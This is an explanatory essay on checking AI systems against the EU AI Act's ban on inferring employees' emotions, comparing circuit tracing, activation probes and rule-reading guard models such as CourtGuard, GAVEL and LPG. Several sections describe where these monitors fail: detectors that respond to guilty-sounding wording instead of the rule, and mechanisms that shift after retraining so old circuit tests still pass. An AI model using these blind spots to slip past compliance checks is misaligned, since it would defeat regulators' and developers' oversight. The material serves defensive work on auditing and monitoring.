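|---|---|
| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Banned |
| It tracks anger in its customers' voices | Outside this ban |
| It analyses employees' emotions only for their own training, and the results cannot affect their jobs | Allowed |
| An employer measures employees' anxiety or boredom | Banned |
| An employer does this where stress or inattention creates a specific danger, as with dangerous machines | Allowed, but only for safety |

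### Turning the rule into an internal property

Only two of the rule's conditions concern what the model computes: whether it infers an emotion, and whether it does so from biometric data. The rest depend on who the person is, what the system is for and what happens to the results.

Suppose two call centres send the same recording to the same model with the same instructions. One shows the output only to the employee, for practice, while the other passes it to the personnel department. The model computes the same activations in both cases, so any check based only on activations must produce the same result for both companies, and that result will be wrong for one of them. This applies to probes as well as circuits, and would still apply if researchers understood the model completely.

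A company could get around this by combining the internal check with records of who is speaking and how each client uses the ratings. The internal check would then only need to detect whether the model inferred an emotion from a voice.

Even this narrower property is hard to define. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Act does not distinguish emotions from moods. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. The Commission includes intentions in the ban, although the article mentions only emotions. Researchers need labelled examples to find a feature or train a probe, and they would have to settle these questions before labelling any. They could not simply copy the labels from the guidelines, which are non-binding. The German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur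 states in *Prohibited practices* that applying the bans requires assessing each case individually.

### Finding and validating a circuit

Researchers could look for a circuit by tracing back from the token that contains the rating. They would look for features that respond to anger and check whether their input came from the sound of the employee's voice or from the words. This matters legally because the ban covers only inferences from the sound of the voice. A probe for anger could give both cases the same score, whereas a graph could provide evidence of which one applies.

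No published work covered so far applies circuit tracing to this kind of speech model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended the method to images, but a speech model would need its own transcoders or a method that works directly with neurons. The basic graphs also don't explain attention, so they wouldn't show why the model took information from one speaker's part of the recording instead of the other's.

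Naming the features is becoming less of an obstacle. *ADAG* scores a description by how well a language model can use it to predict what activates a group of neurons and which outputs the group promotes. A score of 1 means a perfect correlation. On questions about state capitals, descriptions written by language models scored about the same as human labels for inputs (0.77) and higher for outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). But researchers already understood this task well, and it involves concepts such as "Texas", which are much clearer than concepts such as "anger".

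A plausible label also doesn't show that a group of neurons affects the model's answer. In the same study, researchers intervened on 25 groups of neurons for a question whose answer was Austin. For 22 of the groups, the model still gave Austin a probability of at least 94%. A circuit for the call-centre tool would need similar tests on new recordings. Even then, a second team might describe the circuit differently, as happened in 73.2% of the pairs of analyses in Mahale's study.

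If researchers find and confirm a path from an angry voice to a low rating, they have good evidence of a problem. But finding no such path in one call shows little about the next, because each graph covers one output from one prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

Tracing more calls raises the chance of finding a rare problem only slowly. Suppose the tool relies on an employee's anger in one call out of 1,000, and researchers trace the rating in 300 random calls. Even with a perfect method, they would have a 74% chance of missing the problem (0.999³⁰⁰). They would need about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of finding it, or about 12,000 if tracing revealed the mechanism in only a quarter of the calls where it occurred. The quarter is an assumption, based on the share of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues got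 satisfying insight.

### Setting a threshold

An automatic check can compare a probe's score with a threshold, but circuit tracing produces a graph with thousands of edges, which someone first has to reduce to a number. That number could be the share of the total influence on the rating that passes through features for emotions.

Suppose this share is 4% in one graph, and error nodes account for another 30%. The true share could be anywhere from 4%, if emotions played no part in the computation behind the error nodes, to 34%, if they accounted for all of it. Pruning more or less of the graph, or counting different features as emotional, would also change these figures.

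The Act bans inferring emotions but sets no minimum influence that an emotion must have on the result, so it does not help to choose a threshold either. A company could choose a threshold that separates known violations from lawful uses, but it would first need many examples of both, with labels that take account of facts outside the recording.

### The cost of one graph

A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model on a prompt. Circuit tracing also needs one backward pass for each target to find the edges into it, and each backward pass takes at most about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limited its graphs to 7,500 features, so one graph could take up to about as much arithmetic as 7,500 forward passes.

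The real figure is probably lower. On average, the target is about halfway through the model, and the backward pass skips the MLP layers, which contain roughly two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Allowing for both gives

7,500 × ½ × ⅓ = 1,250 forward passes

The range of 1,250 to 7,500 is a rough estimate that leaves out the transcoder's own arithmetic and the time needed to move data.

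Published times for circuit tracing vary widely. Some of the longest come from *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, the kind of model at issue in the Act's ban on fake intimate images.

| Source | What it traced | Time for one graph |
|---|---|---|
| *DifFRACT* | Two image generators | 23 and 46 minutes on average, on one A100 chip |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | A simple question about an image | 20 minutes on one H100 |
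| *ADAG* | An arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B | About 8.6 seconds of H100 time |
| Neuronpedia | A short prompt typed by a user | "A few seconds" |

The *ADAG* figure of 8.6 chip-seconds per prompt comes from tracing 10,000 prompts in about six hours on four chips. An H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model once, which is roughly the shortest time for a forward pass on one short prompt. Tracing a prompt therefore takes as long as about 1,700 forward passes. This is only a rough check, because *ADAG* traces neurons and uses a different cut-off, but the result falls within the estimated range.

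A probe that reads every layer adds about 0.0007% to the computation in a forward pass. By these estimates, one graph takes between 180 million and a billion times as much computation as the probe. The probe covers every token in the prompt, while the graph explains only one token of the output.

Longer inputs make the comparison worse. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, so a 32-token prompt would already have about 7,500. A ten-minute call might have 2,000 tokens and 470,000 active features, and a limit of 7,500 would keep less than 2% of them. Without a limit, the computation needed would grow roughly with the square of the call's length, because a longer call needs more backward passes and each pass covers more tokens.

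If the call-centre tool handled a million calls a day, tracing the rating in every call would take 100 H100s running all day, even at *ADAG*'s speed on short prompts. If the tool also wrote a 200-word summary of each call, tracing every word would take at least 20,000 H100s.

But a company does not have to trace every call. At the same speed, the sample of 12,000 calls would take about 29 hours on one chip. If a probe flagged one call in 1,000, tracing the ratings in those calls would take less than two and a half hours a day. Real calls are longer, so these figures are too low, but a large developer could provide many times more computing time. The computing time needed explains why nobody would run circuit tracing on every request, but not why companies don't use it to examine samples or flagged cases. For those, the bigger problem is that the graph would not settle the legal question.

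### After an update, and in other hands

When the developer releases a new version of the model, researchers have to repeat much of this work. Anyone using *circuit-tracer* would need new transcoders, which can take thousands of chip-hours to train. Tracing neurons directly, as *ADAG* does, avoids this step, but researchers would still have to confirm that the circuit exists in the new version and that the threshold still works. In Somani's experiments, further training moved a mechanism to another part of the model, so a test of the old circuit could pass while the model did the same thing using different components.

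A probe may also need retraining and a new threshold, but the developer can run the new model once on the saved recordings, collect the activations and refit the probe without having to interpret a graph.

The call centre could do neither if it used the model through an API. The ban applies to organisations that use a system as well as to those that sell it, so the call centre has a legal duty but no access to the activations. The model's developer has the activations but may not know whether the ratings affect anyone's pay. A regulator may start with neither the activations nor that knowledge. The parties would have to share information, and the regulator would still need a way to confirm that the developer had traced the same model that the call centre used.

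### A yardstick for automatic compliance

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that AI systems are becoming too large and change too quickly for people to check their compliance by hand. It proposes an automatic process in which an *Inspector* examines the system and diagnoses any violation, and a *Mechanic* then fixes the problem, for example by filtering a dataset or retraining a model. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no violation.

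The Inspector needs complete, current information about everything that affects compliance, including the system's intended use. If an untrusted supplier provides any of this information, someone must be able to verify it. The Inspector must also be fast and accurate. Marino and Lane particularly want it to avoid passing a system that breaks the rules, because the Mechanic would then leave the violation in place. The Inspector's diagnosis must be detailed enough to identify what the Mechanic should repair.

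Marino and Lane do not rate circuits or probes. Applying their goals to the call-centre example gives the following results.

| Goal | Circuit tracing | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information | Poor: one output, without the legal context | Poor: every call, but without the legal context |
| Current information | Poor: the graph comes later, and an update requires new work | Good until the model changes |
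| Verifiable information | Poor: outsiders cannot easily confirm the model and settings | Poor: outsiders cannot easily confirm that the probe ran |
| Speed | Poor | Good |
| Accuracy | Unknown, and analysts may disagree | Measurable for "sounds angry", unknown for "breaks the rule" |
| Help with repairs | Fair: suggests which features and inputs mattered | Poor: gives a score and a place in the call |

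The probe is faster and keeps up with the system better, which matters most for live use. Neither method gives an Inspector all the information it needs, but an Inspector could use either one alongside documents, logs and ordinary tests. Marino and Lane mention test suites that run on the model and language models that read a system's documentation, but note that nobody has yet combined these into an Inspector that examines everything.

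Circuit tracing has an advantage for repairs, but it matters little under this rule. If the tool's rating depends on anger, a Mechanic could suppress the model's features for anger. This would also stop the model from recognising angry customers, which the ban allows, or from helping a safety system covered by an exception. Changing the tool would usually be better, for instance by giving the model only a transcript to rate, and the Mechanic can do that without a circuit.

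Marino and Lane also note that an outside auditor or regulator may deliberately be given limited access to the system, and so may not be able to tell the Mechanic exactly what to repair. The developer's own Inspector could give a better diagnosis, but outsiders would have less reason to trust it.

Marino and Lane acknowledge a more basic objection, that compliance is often a matter of judgement. They propose a benchmark of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, with diagnoses written by human experts. If the experts disagreed about the call centre's training exercise, the benchmark would have no correct answer to measure either method against. A company could still automate the clear cases and send the rest to a lawyer.

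### The case for circuits as audit evidence

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue the opposite in *Interpretability as Alignment*. Training a model to behave well can leave unsafe reasoning in place, they say, so auditors, certifiers and insurers need evidence of what causes its behaviour. They believe mechanistic interpretability can provide this evidence through interventions. They therefore want developers to design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and permanent records that link each decision to the circuits behind it.

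The call-centre tool shows why circuit tracing is appealing. An auditor could re-record a call with the same words in a calmer voice. If the rating rose, the auditor would know that the voice affects it, but not whether the tool marks down loud speech directly or infers anger from the loudness and marks that down. The Commission treats these cases differently, because noticing a raised voice is outside the ban unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A circuit might show whether the tool infers anger as an intermediate step, as the Dallas graph showed a step through Texas.

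To make a convincing case, the auditor would have to show that the supposed anger feature represents anger. It should activate on quiet anger but not on cheerful shouting, and suppressing it should change the rating. That evidence would give a regulator good reason to investigate further. The final decision would still depend on how the employer used the rating, and perhaps on the tool's documentation, which might state that it measures emotional tone.

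The argument is weaker for routine certification. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, an auditor checks that a model's circuits for detecting bias activate appropriately for different demographic groups. Activity alone doesn't show that a circuit affects the decision, and it could look right while the decisions remained unfair. Comparing decisions across the groups would test for unfair outcomes more directly. Sengupta and colleagues also suggest that certifiers could repeat the same interventions on each new version, but a passing result would not rule out a second mechanism outside the circuit.

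Recording the circuits behind every decision would also take as much computation as tracing all traffic. A model designed for inspection might need much less, but Sengupta and colleagues accept that the design constraints could make it less capable. Their paper proposes a design but does not test it on a deployed system.

They acknowledge that mechanistic methods do not yet scale to frontier models and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", a persuasive explanation that fails under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence. Such an explanation would be worse than none if a company used it instead of tests that would have found the problem. Circuit tracing is therefore better suited to investigating a specific suspicion than to certifying that a model complies with the rules.

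### Which obstacles could disappear

The engineering obstacles are the most likely to shrink. Tracing neurons removes the need for transcoders, and language models can already write many of the labels. *DeltaTrace* (2026) presents an attribution method that takes much less compute, using two forward passes and one backward pass to score how much each source contributed to a complete response. It doesn't map the steps in between, so it could not distinguish loudness from anger, but it shows that some questions about causes can be answered without thousands of passes.

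Long tasks will probably remain difficult to interpret for longer than short ones. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that a full mechanistic understanding of AI agents on such tasks is "far beyond current capabilities". They consider it more realistic to study particular mechanisms, such as those that lead a model to follow harmful instructions. For legal compliance, they expect records of an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and results to matter more than an account of its reasoning.

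Better tracing cannot reveal the call centre's personnel policy, because the policy is not in the model's activations. Nor would it fully solve the problem of showing that a mechanism is absent. Formal proofs can cover every input in a defined range, as they already do for some small networks, but someone would first have to define "inferring an emotion" mathematically. Any such definition could miss cases that a court would include.

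Incentives could change faster than either the science or the law's definitions. Companies can usually meet the Act's duties without evidence from a model's internals, and they have had little pressure to go further. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, and a company that searches its own model for violations may find one it then has to correct.

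*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will make compliance cheaper by taking over many of its tasks, including interpretability. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once automation has made compliance cheap enough. Lawmakers could use such a trigger to require circuit evidence later without imposing the cost now. However, companies that opposed the rule would have little reason to develop the tools that would bring it into force. A trigger based only on cost could also take effect as soon as graphs became cheap, even if two analysts would still give a regulator different accounts of the same model. The law would therefore need to set a standard of reliability for circuit evidence as well as a price.

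## Which checks can take on a new rule without retraining?

A company needs a working check when a rule changes, long before anyone settles how reliable circuit evidence is. A standard activation probe would need new labelled examples, refitting and a new threshold. Other checks keep the rule outside the trained part, either as text given to a language model or as a short formula that combines concepts a detector is already trained to pick out. Editing the text or formula takes little time, but it helps only if the check's verdict depends on what was edited.

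Developers can also train a check on the law. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) had a language model write one prohibited and one permitted case for each chain of clauses in the AI Act and in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on half of the cases and reported average accuracy gains of about 10% and 12% on the rest. The model learned the law as it stood in 2025, so a developer using this method would have to generate new cases and retrain the model to cover the bans that the EU added in 2026.

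### Giving a language model the rule to read

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) turns each check into a debate about a written policy. Software cuts the policy documents into passages and retrieves the ones most similar to the response under review. One language model argues that the response breaks the policy, and another defends the response. After two rounds, a third model acts as judge and scores the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

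The operator changes the rule by replacing the documents. The team tested this by replacing a general safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and giving the system 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% of the edits correctly without training for the task.

That result is weaker evidence of adaptability than it seems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a single model that accepts a written policy, also scored 90%, and the ordinary model it is based on scored 86%. That four-edit difference could be due to chance. Language models' training data also probably includes a lot about Wikipedia vandalism, so they may not need the policy to recognise it.

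The team also tested the system on 33 cases about privacy and copyright, using the text of EU laws. A legal expert agreed with the system on 31 of them (93.9%). However, the expert was reviewing the system's verdicts and reasoning, and might have agreed less often if judging the cases independently. Accuracy on one benchmark rose by 4.7 percentage points when Suleymanov and colleagues added OpenAI's usage policies to the original safety policy, which is some evidence that the documents matter.

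The flexibility makes each check slower, because two rounds of debate and a judgement require five model responses, plus the search for passages. The search could also miss an important exception whose wording doesn't resemble the response.

A single guard model can check text against a supplied rule in one response. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. They had GPT-5 extract rules from each source in its original language, then generated queries that break each rule and similar queries that comply with it. They used part of this data to train two guard models. The larger, BabelGuard-7B, can read a rule along with the text it checks. It reports whether the text is unsafe in general and whether it breaks the rule, then names the rule and gives a short reason.

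The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe) and *recall* (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Guard model | Receives the rule | Simple queries | Disguised queries | Model responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
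| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Yes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | No | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | No | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

BabelGuard-7B did best in every column, but it missed about half of the unsafe responses. The small BabelGuard model matched gpt-oss-safeguard on simple queries without seeing the rule, so a guard can evidently do well on those queries by recognising what a violation usually sounds like. The rule may matter more for harder queries, although the larger models could also do better on them because of their size.

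An operator can give BabelGuard-7B an edited rule as text, but Zhao and colleagues also trained the model in stages to imitate gradual policy updates, adding new rules while preserving its performance on old ones. They describe adapting to an entirely new regulatory system as "an open problem". Such material can go out of date quickly. President Trump revoked one of their sources, Executive Order 14110 on AI, in January 2025.

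*Latent policy guardrails* are designed to make this kind of check faster. The guard model in Li, Zhao and Xiao's *LPG* (2026) takes a policy and a request, analyzes the user's intent, and then assesses the risk under the policy. It is trained on a teacher model's reasoning to carry out both steps in a small number of *latent tokens*, vectors that it processes instead of writing out its reasoning in words. It ran about 5 times as fast as the strongest guard that reasons in words, and 11 times as fast as a general reasoning model of similar size.

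Despite its name, this guard is a separate model that reads text, not the activations of the model it monitors, so a company can use it with a closed model. But people can't read the guard's latent tokens, so it is harder for them to check whether it applied the policy.

### Building rules from activations

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share short, readable rules for recognising attacks. Its rules refer to *cognitive elements*, which are things a model may be doing at a particular token, such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link.

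To teach a detector one element, the researchers collect hundreds of short texts that express it. They ask the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record the outputs of its attention layers as it writes. This produced clearer signals than having the model only read the texts. A classifier then learns to give every token a separate probability for each element. It detected 95.5% of the examples on average using attention outputs and 82.3% using MLP outputs.

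A rule combines the elements with "and", "or" and "not". Under a rule against phishing, for example, the system refuses if the model is both creating content and directing someone to click something, grant access or give personal information. The program records which elements have appeared within a window of tokens, typically the whole conversation, and checks whether they satisfy the rule.

A company can add an exception by editing the formula, without changing the model or the classifier. If the exception involves an element that the classifier wasn't trained to detect, someone has to write new example texts and retrain the classifier. The company also has to retrain the classifier for a new version of the monitored model, but it can reuse the texts.

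An ordinary program applies the formula, so editing the formula is certain to change how the system treats the elements it detects, but the system can miss elements. If it detects each element 95.5% of the time and the errors are independent, a rule that requires two elements catches 91% of violations (0.955²), and one that requires four catches 83%. A missed element in an exception causes a false alarm instead.

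A formula can also be too crude. If the window covers the whole conversation, the phishing rule would match a conversation in which the model writes a birthday poem and later tells the user which button to click to print it. A shorter window would help but could miss a scam that develops slowly.

Detectors built from neurons could remove the need for example texts. Shone and Dunlap use a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons whose descriptions, most activating passages and output words match the concept they want to detect. The activity of those neurons then serves as the detector. These detectors generally recognised harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

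For each new rule, this method requires a new description and another selection of neurons. The company would still need some labelled cases to set a threshold and measure errors. The neurons detect a concept, such as a cyberattack, but not whether a rule allows it. Natural language autoencoders need no preset concept either, but they generate far too much text per activation to check every request.

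Tying decisions to named concepts is older than these tools. In 2024, Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah built a language model for regulation that had to classify text using features defined by people. This made its decisions easier to inspect but reduced its classification performance by about 7%. People who used the model still worked faster than people without AI assistance. GAVEL avoids this trade-off by adding a detector and leaving the monitored model unchanged, but this means its rules describe what the detector picks up and do not constrain how the model reaches its answers.

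The table compares the work that each kind of check requires after a change.

| Check | Edited rule | Rule with a new concept | New version of the monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Relabel and refit | Relabel and refit | Refit |
| CourtGuard | Replace the document | Replace the document | No retraining |
| BabelGuard-7B, LPG | Replace the text | Replace the text, perhaps retrain | No retraining |
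| GAVEL | Edit the formula | Write example texts and retrain the classifier | Retrain the classifier on the same texts |
| Selected neurons | Select again if the concept changes | Select again | Check the neurons or select again |

Even where the table lists no retraining, the company has to test the check again with the new rule, because adding a rule is easier than getting the check to apply it correctly.

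### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

One way to test whether a check applies its rule is to change the rule while keeping the case the same. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues did this with five open language models in *Verdict Without the Rule* (October 2026). They used up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas, including data protection, finance and online platform policies. For every case, they deleted the rule, swapped it for one from a different area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". They counted how often the verdict changed.

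| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Obligations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The first four are general-purpose models. With the correct rule, they were right in 90–92% of cases, and without any rule, their accuracy stayed within 4 points of that. A company that looked only at accuracy could easily think the models were applying the law.

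Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was right 51% of the time. It called 98.5% of cases compliant, so its verdicts could change very little. The team had put regulatory text into a slot designed for 14 fixed safety categories, so the result mainly shows the danger of using a classifier for a job it wasn't trained to do.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a model may know that selling medical records to criminals is illegal without reading the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases out of almost 4,000. Swapping the rule changed 73–100% of verdicts in these cases, so the models can respond to a rule. This figure is probably inflated, because selecting cases whose verdicts had already changed once favours those where the model was close to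 undecided.

The prompts also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so a model couldn't have used the important clause if it came later. Sensitivity also depended on the task. When Llama-3.3-70B compared a statement with an excerpt from a contract, changes to the statement altered 32% of its verdicts. The results therefore support testing each system on cases like the ones it will handle, but they don't show that language models generally ignore rules.

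Two attempted remedies failed. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict didn't significantly improve any of them, and it made Qwen2.5-7B 2.8 points less accurate on the cases where verdicts had seemed least sensitive to the rule. Steering activations in two of the models towards "compliant" or "non-compliant" didn't help significantly either.

### What the faster detectors respond to

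*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, examined probes and guard models in more detail. It tested a probe built from the difference between average activations for compliant and non-compliant cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from the wrong area of law. With the rule but no case, it fell to 0.563 (chance is 0.5).

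The probe apparently detects whether a case sounds like a violation. A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews did almost as well, with an average AUROC of 0.914. Many benchmarks cannot reveal this problem. In four of the seven public compliance benchmarks the team examined, a program that only counts words could score highly without seeing the rule.

The researchers therefore built a test in which neither the rule alone nor the case alone reveals the answer. Each group has two rules and two cases. In a made-up example, one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other requires it to keep data for at least 90 days. The cases are a company that kept its data for 400 days and another that kept its data for 30.

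| | Kept for 400 days | Kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

A detector that ignores the rule gives each company the same verdict in both rows, so it can never get all four answers right. Reading both texts isn't enough either, if the detector simply adds up evidence from each. Let r₁ and r₂ be what the two rules contribute to its score, c₁ and c₂ what the two cases contribute, and t the threshold for a violation. The two violations require

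r₁ + c₁ > t and r₂ + c₂ > t

so the four numbers must add up to more than 2t. The two compliant combinations require

r₁ + c₂ ≤ t and r₂ + c₁ ≤ t

so the same four numbers must add up to no more than 2t, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the rule with the case by the layer that the probe reads.

The full test has 200 such groups. The labels come from comparing numbers, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement. Random guessing would get all four answers right in 6.25% of groups (0.5⁴).

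| Check | Groups with all four answers right |
|---|---|
| Activation probe, used as built | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on this kind of case | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0–0.5% |
| LPG | 1.0% |
| Language model that answers in one token | 0% |
| The same language model, reasoning step by step | 74.4% |

The last result comes from only 40 groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85%. The step-by-step version also used much more computation. Still, the difference is large enough to show that the task is solvable and that the same model can do far better when it works through the comparison in writing.

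The LPG result is particularly relevant because that guard was designed to follow a supplied policy. In a separate test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with a version that permitted the same conduct. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it identified the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time. A guard may therefore cite the right clause without applying it, and the same could be true of the rules BabelGuard names and the passages CourtGuard quotes. The study did not test BabelGuard, CourtGuard or GAVEL. CourtGuard's written debate most closely resembles the successful method, but it needs the same test before anyone can assume it works.

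The October study applied a similar probe to the general-purpose models. Changing the rule moved the probe's score by 13–23% of its usual size, so the rule had only a small influence on the direction the probe reads. The models may represent the rule in other directions.

### A proposal for combining the checks

These results suggest running activation or text checks live and using circuit analysis offline to test whether those checks respond to the right thing. This is a proposal, not current practice. Lindsey's priorities for Anthropic's team pair similar tasks, but for misaligned behaviour rather than new laws.

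A fast activation check would screen every request and pass suspicious ones to a language model that reads the current rule and reasons step by step. In the earlier example of a million requests, the screen flagged 1,090. Checking those by debate, with five model responses per check, would take about 5,450 responses, compared with five million for checking every request.

The second check reviews only what the first one flags. If a new rule permits something that used to be illegal, the old screen will keep flagging it, but the language model can dismiss those alarms. If the rule bans something that used to look harmless, the screen may never flag it. The company would then have to add an element to a GAVEL formula, select other neurons or retrain a probe before relying on the two checks together.

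Before the new rule takes effect, the company could write pairs of rules and cases like those in the data-retention example and run both checks on them. This requires no access to activations beyond what the screen already uses. If a check fails, or testers suspect that it passes for the wrong reason, they could use circuit analysis to trace the verdict backwards and see whether it depends on the 90-day limit and the 400 days together, or mainly on words that make the company sound guilty.

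If the graph suggested a reliance on guilty-sounding words, the testers could write violations in a cheerful tone and lawful cases in an alarming one. The results would show whether the suspicion was right, even if another analyst would have drawn a different circuit. A circuit used this way only has to suggest a useful test, a much lower standard than serving as evidence in a regulatory filing.

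Guard models are also easier to trace than the systems they monitor, because many have only a few billion parameters and their verdict is a single token. A company that has only API access to its main model can still run an open guard model and examine its weights. Researchers could also trace back from the detector's score in an activation screen, but they would need access to the monitored model's internals.

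The comparison between the rule and the case may be the hardest part to trace, because it depends on attention, which basic attribution graphs don't explain. The newer methods for tracing attention could help, but nobody has yet shown that they can explain a guard's verdict on a legal rule. The step-by-step checks that did best are even harder to trace, because their verdicts depend on many written tokens. For these, testers could start by editing a step in the written reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes.
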